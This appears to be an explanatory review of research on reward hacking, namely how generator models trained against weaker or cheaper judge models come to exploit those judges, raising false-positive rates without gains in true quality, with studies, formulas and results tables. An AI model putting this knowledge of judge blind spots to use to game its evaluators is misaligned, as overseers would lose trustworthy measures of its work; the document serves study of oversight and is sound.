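# How the capability gap between generator and critic models affects whether critics can be exploited

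## Generators, critics and what it means to exploit a critic

A critic is a model that assesses the output of another model, the generator. It can give a verdict of right or wrong, a numerical score or a written criticism. A critic that gives verdicts or scores is usually called a judge, though some papers call it a verifier or reward model. Developers of language models rely on critics in training, testing and everyday use, and the critic is often smaller, older or cheaper than the generator it checks. The capability gap is the amount by which the generator's ability exceeds the critic's. Exploitation, also called reward hacking or judge hacking, occurs when the critic's approval rises without a matching rise in true quality. To detect it, researchers need a gold standard, which is a reference, such as an answer key or a stronger judge, that plays no part in the training reward.

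### Why models judge other models

A short program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run tests on code, but much of what people want from AI systems can't be checked this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give writing quality and open-ended research as examples of such "fuzzy" tasks. They add that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is far too long for people to judge quickly. They expect developers to use current models to provide the rewards for training future ones. The critic would then normally be the weaker model.

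Volume is another reason. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. In research mathematics, few people have the expertise to judge a given proof, and each proof takes them a long time.

Weaker critics usually cost less to run, which is a reason to use them even where strong ones exist. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, estimated that grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with the small open model Gemma 4 26B. Most of the difference comes from Gemma's lower token prices, though the Opus procedure also used more calls per task.

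### Three uses of a critic

A critic can supply a training reward, filter a large pool of samples, or review finished work without sending feedback to the generator. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the uses of reward models in nearly the same way, calling them policy optimization, selection and monitoring.

When the critic's score is the training reward, training strengthens the generator's habits that score well. Papers on reinforcement learning call the generator the policy. When a model supplies the reward, they call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Experimenters often use a frozen judge, meaning a critic whose weights stay fixed while the generator's change.

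When a critic is used as a filter, it selects from many answers and the generator does not learn from its choices. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from December 2025, when a team at Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The team could not read 700 attempted proofs, so it used an AI verifier to narrow them down. The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

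A critic used as a reviewer reads work before it goes into use and reports to people. OpenAI runs its code reviewer on every pull request inside the company. Trębacz and colleagues argue that such a reviewer should not also serve as the training reward. False alarms are acceptable in a training reward, which is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, but engineers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many. They also warn that a generator trained hard against one critic may pick up habits that make later review by the same critic less reliable.

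Training, filtering and reviewing put different amounts of pressure on the critic. Training moves the generator towards whatever the critic approves. Filtering doesn't change the generator, but it still selects the outputs the critic approves, including those it approves by mistake. A critic used as a reviewer faces neither kind of pressure unless someone keeps revising the work until it passes, or trains a later model on the critic's verdicts.

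### Two error rates and an identity

Two rates describe the accuracy of a judge that answers yes or no. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Both vary a good deal between judges. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a standard mathematics test. It also cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Judges seem to err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60% to 65% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted.

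Many judges give a score, and the experimenter chooses the threshold for acceptance. Lowering the threshold raises the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, so researchers also use the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

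The share of all answers that a judge accepts follows from its two error rates and the generator's accuracy:

acceptance rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the identity from the law of total probability and warn that some reported gains of AI models may be only judge error. In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, 62 in all. The acceptance rate of 62% is close to the true accuracy of 60% only because the 6 right answers it rejects nearly offset the 8 wrong ones it accepts.

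The same judge is a much worse filter on hard problems. Of the 62 answers it accepted, 87% were right, but if only 5 answers in 100 are right, it accepts an average of 4.5 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so about four in five accepted answers are wrong. Something like this probably happened with the Erdős problems. Even if all 488 answers the verifier rejected were wrong, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%, close to the hypothetical judge's 20%.

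*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programs that let a model try again until its code passes a set of tests. More attempts do not change the chance that a passing answer is wrong, which puts a ceiling on accuracy. The paper also found that passing code from weaker models was wrong more often than passing code from stronger ones. This is compatible with the idea that stronger generators are more dangerous to a critic, because the paper measures the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share rises whenever the generator's accuracy falls, even if the false-positive rate stays the same.

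### How training finds a judge's errors

Reinforcement learning against a judge needs no intent to deceive on the generator's part. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, one training step runs as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average of the group.
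4. It adjusts the generator's weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

These steps reinforce right and wrong answers equally if the judge accepts them. Over hundreds of steps, the kinds of wrong answer that the judge tends to accept replace the kinds it tends to reject. A frozen judge's false-positive rate rises even though its verdict on any given answer stays the same, because the rate is an average over the wrong answers that the generator writes, and those have changed.

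In the invented case, suppose that training raises the judge's false-positive rate from 20% to 80% and leaves the generator's accuracy at 60%. Out of 100 answers, the judge now accepts 54 right ones and 32 wrong ones, so the acceptance rate rises from 62% to 86% with no gain in accuracy. Correcting for the judge's error rates would make the estimate worse if those rates were measured before training. Solving the identity for accuracy with the old rates gives (0.86 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 94%, when the true accuracy is 60%.

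A flaw in a judge earns the generator no reward unless the generator produces an answer that triggers it, so not every flaw leads to exploitation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on mathematics problems against seven judges. They watched for 14 known kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept. Before each run, they measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it (the false-positive rate), then multiplied the two. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. The kind with the highest product took hold first in all 12, while the kind with the highest false-positive rate did so in only six. Without intervention, the model produced these empty answers only 19 times in 174,760 samples, so the researchers had to plant them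 in its earlier training data to see any exploitation.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the model rarely solved. This is because the algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group, so it reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when the judge accepts few others. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5; if it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. On a hard problem, the accepted answer is often wrong, and it gets the large weight. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, though, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

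Training steps are a poor basis for comparing runs, since some runs change the generator faster than others. Researchers therefore also report the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the trained generator and its starting point. For each answer the trained generator writes, they divide its probability under the trained generator by its probability under the original and take the natural logarithm, then average the results over answers. A value of zero means the generator hasn't changed. A value of 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means a typical answer has become about 150 times more probable. If one judge is fooled at a lower KL divergence than another, the generator had to change less to fool it.

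### The gap account and the critic account

According to the gap account, exploitability depends on how far the generator's capability exceeds the critic's. The intuition is that a more able generator makes errors that a less able critic cannot recognize. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the DeepMind blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a weaker frozen judge, which the model learned to exploit. They say that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

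On the critic account, exploitability depends on how accurate the critic is and where its blind spots lie. Any generator, strong or weak, can exploit a critic that accepts many wrong answers if it can produce those answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compares the two accounts, calling them the gap account and the judge account. If the gap account is right, a fixed critic becomes less safe as generators improve, and developers would have to keep upgrading it. A sufficiently accurate critic might remain useful even after the generator surpasses it if the critic account is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. In that case, the two accounts would be explanations of how soon and how badly a critic fails.

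An experiment that varies only one of the two models cannot tell the accounts apart. A better critic shrinks the gap, so both accounts predict less exploitation. A better generator widens the gap but also changes the kinds of errors that reach the critic. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers, found that the generator's strength affects how well verifiers catch errors. A crossed design, with several generators and several critics, helps because it includes pairs with the same gap but different critics. If abilities are rated on a single scale, for example, the gap is 2 both for a generator rated 3 with a critic rated 1 and for a generator rated 4 with a critic rated 2. The gap account predicts equal exploitation in these pairs, while the critic account predicts less in the pair with the better critic.

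A critic's blind spots depend partly on which generator it is paired with, which blurs the line between the accounts. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models each judged wrong answers that all six had given to questions about medical images. Each model accepted its own errors more readily than the others' errors, although it was not told which model had written each answer. Strong judges also make different mistakes from one another. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

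A critic's accuracy therefore depends on which generator it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two generators. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one generator's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also an imperfect predictor of training results. Plesner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model against various judges and found that the judge that agreed more closely with a stronger reference model sometimes produced the worse result, though very poor agreement was still a warning sign.

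Parameter count is the easiest measure of the capability gap to obtain, but one of the worst. In Wang's experiments, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters solved 58.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, while a generator two and a half times its size solved 61%. Judges of nearly equal size also differed widely in how much a generator could learn to fool them through training. On a scale from 0 (no rise in the false-positive rate) to 1 (the judge ends up accepting every wrong answer), three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same generator.

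Model size is a misleading measure of capability partly because release dates differ. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that capability per parameter doubles about every three months, so a new small model can match an older large one. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no such trend for factual knowledge across 100 open models, where it still depends nearly entirely on size. A small new critic may therefore keep up with a larger, older generator on mathematics but lag well behind it on questions that require obscure facts.

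## Why errors from stronger generators are harder to catch

The capability-gap explanation assumes that stronger generators make errors that weaker critics fail to recognize. Researchers can test this without training any models by collecting wrong answers from many generators, showing them to many critics, and counting the rejections. The generators don't learn from the critics' verdicts, so the results describe the errors that models make when they aren't rewarded for convincing a critic.

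### Rejection rates across 15 generators

*Variation in Verification* used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of the 15 served as both generator and judge. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems. Every generator answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a model's strength by its share of correct answers. The capability gap here is therefore the generator's share minus the judge's. The judge saw the problem and the worked solution but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning, then labeled the solution correct or incorrect.

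Stronger generators fail on fewer problems, and those tend to be harder, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore kept only the problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer from each generator for each problem. On these problems, nearly every judge rejected fewer errors as the generators got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Generator strength had much less effect on whether judges accepted right answers. Most judges accepted more than 70% of them, and the share approached 100% for the strongest generators. The pattern held in all three subjects. In mathematics, it also held with two other judging prompts and with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B.

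Qwen3-32B is a better solver than Qwen2.5-72B despite having fewer than half the parameters. In one band of hard mathematics problems, it solved about 60%, against about 40% for the larger model. The judge therefore faced a stronger generator in one case and a weaker one in the other, and the result is what the gap account predicts. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and may share blind spots, which could exaggerate the result. Mistakes in the answer keys could also exaggerate it, because a strong generator is more likely to give the true answer where the key is wrong, and the study would then count the judge's correct acceptance as a false positive.

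### Fewer careless mistakes

The researchers attribute the trend to stronger generators making fewer surface-level errors (self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and solutions that never reach a final answer). They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong responses for such errors, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

In one of their examples, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the probability is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then counted the case it had just labelled odd as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this solution and worked out the right answer while judging it. GPT-4o left out the case in which both pick 2 and reached 25/36 by otherwise sound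 steps. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's. A judge can evidently miss an error in a coherent solution even when it is able to solve the problem itself.

The link between surface errors and rejection is a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether judges would accept weak generators' solutions once the careless mistakes were removed. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) comes closer to such a test by using wrong answers of differing plausibility to the same 1,929 questions. The judging model readily rejected the clearly wrong answers, so its general tendency to accept answers seems to depend on how hard they are to evaluate.

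Strong generators may also catch their easy errors before a judge sees the output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If these checks work, the errors that reach a judge are the ones the generator missed when it checked.

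### Shared mistakes

A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that a judge helps most when it comes from a different family than the generator. Stronger solvers wrongly accepted slightly fewer answers from other families, but more from themselves and their own family. This result doesn't fully separate the effect of family similarity from that of generator strength, because strong models tend to come from families with other strong models. This problem applies less to the bias that *Verification Mirage* found in models judging their own errors, because the paper's statistical model accounted for each judge's leniency and for how readily judges in general accepted each generator's errors.

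Using a judge from another developer may help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Adding more judges also has limits. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that nine leading judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

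### When a better solver is a better judge

*Variation in Verification* also examined how a judge's own solving ability affects its verdicts. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A coin toss would score 0.5. Across all problems, balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with solving ability. The relationship looks different when the problems are sorted by difficulty, measured by the 15 models' average solving rate.

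On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a model's accuracy in judging solutions rose linearly with its ability to solve the problems, with a correlation above 0.9. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and another model about 50%, but Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy was only modestly higher, at about 0.75 compared with about 0.70.

On hard problems, judging accuracy plateaus even as solving ability rises. Where the average solving rate was 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, although Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. The researchers call this regime threshold-limited and suggest that reliable judging requires a level of solving ability that none of the models reached on these problems, and that gains below that level make little difference.

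Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. Something other than solving ability must explain the difference, perhaps skill at finding subtle errors in another model's reasoning.

Hard problems also cause judges to reject right answers. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the generator's, so they can reject a right answer when their own is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. With multiple-choice questions, this method can make a judge less accurate than random guessing. If there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong answers, those that match its own. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.25.

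An appendix reports the same tests with two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes. These judges rejected more errors as problems got easier, whereas the ordinary judges showed no consistent trend. Longer reasoning may lead a judge to use its ability to solve a problem, which Qwen2.5-72B failed to do on the prime-number problem. The thinking judges still rejected fewer errors from stronger generators, though their rejection rates seem to have fallen only to middling levels.

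### What filtering gains

These error rates determine how useful a judge is as a filter. Suppose a weak generator is right half the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. About 74% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 24 points. Suppose a strong generator is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only 2 points. Filtering cuts the difference in accuracy between the two generators from 30 points to 8.

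*Variation in Verification* found the same effect with GPT-4o as the judge. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. When only the answers GPT-4o accepted were kept, the difference fell to 2.5 points, so this filtering closed 75.7% of the gap. Over all problems in a subject, filtering closed less of the gap, between 30% and 50% for most pairs of generators.

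A stronger judge did not always filter errors better. GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similar gains on very easy problems, on very hard problems and on answers from strong generators, and in these cases the gains were about 10 points at most. On verbal reasoning problems answered by the strongest generator, both judges rejected fewer than half of the errors, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the best current models are far stronger, so they might filter well where it did not.

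### Judges trained on older generators

Developers often train a judge on labelled answers from current generators and keep using it as new ones appear. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges work on answers from newer generators. The study divided generators into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group that solved 42% to 50%. For each test item, the judge had to pick the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong answer by the same generator. The judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

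The table gives the percentage accuracy of three judges on answers from the weaker generators, then on answers from the stronger ones. The training method was direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of good and bad judgements.

| Judge's training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 → 27.8 | 33.8 → 29.1 | 40.8 → 38.0 |
| Weaker generators | 39.4 → 33.9 | 56.4 → 54.9 | 68.6 → 65.4 |
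| Stronger generators | 39.6 → 40.9 | 57.2 → 59.2 | 66.3 → 69.7 |

Every judge trained on the weaker generators did worse on the stronger ones, by an average of 3.6 points across three training methods. But the same models lost an average of 3.5 points without any judge training, which suggests that the drop came mostly from the stronger generators' answers being harder to judge and little from outdated training data.

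Training judges on the stronger generators' answers improved their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, depending on the judge and the method. In most cases, the judge then did better on the stronger generators' answers than on the weaker ones'. Judges could therefore learn to catch more of these errors from labelled examples. Such labels require an answer key or another gold standard, which is often missing for the fuzzy tasks where developers most need judges.

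Training judges from scratch on the stronger generators' answers improved accuracy more than updating existing judges with further training on those answers. The three judges gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points when trained from scratch, and 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points when updated. These gains are calculated from the paper's table of accuracies, though its discussion is more favourable to updating. New questions often reduced accuracy more than new generators did, with accuracy up to 10.2 points lower on questions that were not in the judge's training data. On a broader set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.8 points lower for stronger generators than for weaker ones.

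### What changes when the verdict becomes a reward

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of five capability levels to summarize texts and criticize summaries. The more capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, even among summaries in which people had found a flaw. But their ability to criticize improved faster, so they were better at finding flaws in their own work than the smaller models were in theirs. Models at every scale were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and the gap stayed about the same, so even the larger models seemed to detect flaws that they failed to explain. Because one model played both roles, the study shows that a critic can keep up with a generator of equal capability, but it does not show whether a weaker critic can oversee a stronger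 generator. Saunders and colleagues also warned that the trend might disappear if reinforcement learning were used to train both the answers and the criticisms.

None of the experiments in this section trained a generator against its judge, so their error rates apply only to mistakes that generators make without such training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that this training can raise the judge's false-positive rate while accuracy stays flat. A low false-positive rate before training does not rule this out.

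Training might also remove the advantage that judges have over weak generators. Self-contradictory solutions tend to earn low rewards, so a weak generator could learn to make its wrong solutions coherent. Its strength before training would then be a poor guide to how far it can exploit the judge. A strong generator may already write coherent wrong solutions, but it also solves more problems correctly, which leaves fewer wrong answers for the reward to reinforce.

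## Testing whether the gap or the critic's own ability matters more

Before chat models were commonly used as judges, OpenAI ran an experiment that bears on the gap and critic accounts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) trained generators of two sizes against critics of many sizes. The critics were reward models, which are language models with an added output that gives each answer a single number. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. If a generator is trained too far to raise this score, the true quality of its answers eventually falls, which the paper calls overoptimization.

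### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality through many training runs would have required people to compare a very large number of answers. To avoid the cost, the team let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the gold standard. The critics under test, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiment had three steps:

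1. A generator wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Each proxy learned to predict these choices from 90,000 of the pairs. The team kept the other 10,000 for testing.
3. The team optimized a generator against a proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score along the way.

They optimized either by reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward, or by best-of-n sampling, which takes n answers from the generator and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

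One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy's own score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Given 30,000, however, it picked a decent answer about a pothole. Results for single questions are erratic, so the trend is clear only in averages over many questions.

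### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized generator and its starting point. For best-of-n sampling, a formula gives it directly:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing among 1,000 answers corresponds to 5.9 nats, and choosing among 60,000 to 10.0 nats. The paper uses the square root of this divergence, d = √KL, as its measure of distance. The average gold score then follows one of two curves:

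best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the rise in the gold score since the start, so R(0) = 0. The coefficient α describes the gold score's gain per unit of distance before losses set in, and β describes how quickly the losses grow. Both come from fitting the curves to data separately for each method. The second curve is infinitely steep at zero, so it does not hold for very small distances.

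In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), having risen by α²/(4β). It returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the value of d at which it occurs. In reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

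Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy would learn to reward length and keep rewarding it even after extra length stopped helping.

KL divergence is a reliable measure of optimization only within a single method, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score.

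### Larger reward models and larger generators

With the generator fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. A generator could therefore train for longer against a larger proxy and reach a higher gold score before quality began to fall, as both accounts predict.

More training data also made proxies more robust. The team suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out pairs would be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If this is right, size matters only because it makes the critic more accurate, which fits the view that the critic's own ability matters more than the gap.

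The generator's size mattered much less. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator and a 6-billion-parameter one against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from training, but it did not overoptimize more. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the proxy overrated their answers by almost the same amount. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, which is larger than one generator and half the size of the other. Whether the generator was bigger than its critic therefore made no visible difference.

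The researchers had expected the larger generator to overoptimize substantially faster. They cautioned that they may have missed a trend because they explored the question only briefly and with two generator sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

Later studies with larger models fit the same pattern. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average gain from training against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the generator grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Larger generators may have had less room to improve, so this drop is not a sign of more exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a more direct test by training generators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini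 checking each answer against a list of criteria. As training went on, GPT-4o-mini marked more criteria as met, and a reference panel of judges rejected a growing share of these new credits. That share grew at a comparable rate for all three generators.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) revises these scaling laws to account for the critic's training data. It derives a limit on how much true quality can rise, which grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization adds nothing unless the proxy gets more data. Extra data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted dependence on M fitted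 the best gains closely (R² of 0.95 to 0.99), though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a single generator without training it, so they do not test the gap account.

### Pairing two generators with eight judges

Wang designed an experiment to separate the two accounts, using prompted chat models as judges instead of trained reward models. The generators were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61%, respectively, of 200 held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The eight judges came from four model families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2) and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang ran 12 of the 16 possible pairings, each two to four times, for 150 to 250 steps of GRPO. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments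 and drafted the paper under his direction.

The judges were frozen and had no answer key. Each read a problem and a proposed solution and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's next word, so the judges could not reason before answering.

Wang defines the gap between a judge and a generator as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy)

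where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Wang measures the judge's AUC on the generator's answers and the generator's own accuracy, both before training. A larger value means that the judge is further ahead, so this gap runs in the opposite direction to the capability gap as defined earlier. The gap account predicts that a larger value will make exploitation slower and shallower. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller generator's answers, which gives 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40.

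Exploitation is measured by the fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and FPR₀ is that rate before training. Wang sets the acceptance threshold for each pairing so that the judge initially accepts 80% of right answers. With the smaller generator, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16.1% of wrong answers before training and about 47% late in training. The fooled fraction is therefore (0.47 − 0.161)/(1 − 0.161), or about 0.37, which means the false-positive rate rose 37% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

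The onset measures how fast the generator learns to fool the judge. It is the first training step at which h reaches a threshold, either 0.3 or 0.5, and stays at or above it for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau measures how far the exploitation goes, and is the value of h over steps 101 to 150.

### Two comparisons chosen in advance

Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang picked out two comparisons for which the gap account and the critic account predict different results. One compared the smaller generator trained against this judge (gap 2.40) with the larger generator trained against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge (gap 1.49). According to the gap account, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to fool, because it was further ahead of its generator. Instead, at the threshold of 0.5, its generator fooled it after about 26 steps,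 compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. The plateau was also 0.40 higher in the run with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

The factor of 3.5 is uncertain because that threshold is a little above the level at which the 7-billion-parameter judge settled, and one of its four runs never reached it. At the threshold of 0.3, the factor was still 2.6. The generator paired with the weaker judge also had to change less, with a KL divergence at onset of 5.0 to 7.3 nats, compared with 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the two runs of the other pairing for which it was recorded.

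In the other comparison, the smaller generator with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 1.76, and the larger generator with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 0.99. The judge with the larger lead over its generator was again exploited sooner, by a factor of 1.9 at the threshold of 0.5.

Each comparison changes both the generator and the judge, but the other pairings show which change matters more. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter judge with the 7-billion-parameter one delayed onset (at the 0.3 threshold) by a factor of 2.0 for the larger generator and 2.8 for the smaller one. Replacing the smaller generator with the larger one delayed onset by a factor of 1.3 under the 3-billion-parameter judge and brought it forward by about a tenth under the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the difference in the first comparison therefore came from the judge.

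### All 12 pairings

The table lists the pairings in order of the judge's AUC. The gap follows from Wang's formula, and the onset is the average step at which h reached 0.3.

| Judge | Generator | AUC | Gap | Onset | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49.4 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17.4 | 0.816 |
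| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.4 | 23.0 | 0.673 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.3 | 17.2 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 0.654 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 18.7 | 0.834 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.9 | 12.9 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14.0 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34.4 | 0.802 |
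| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.965 |

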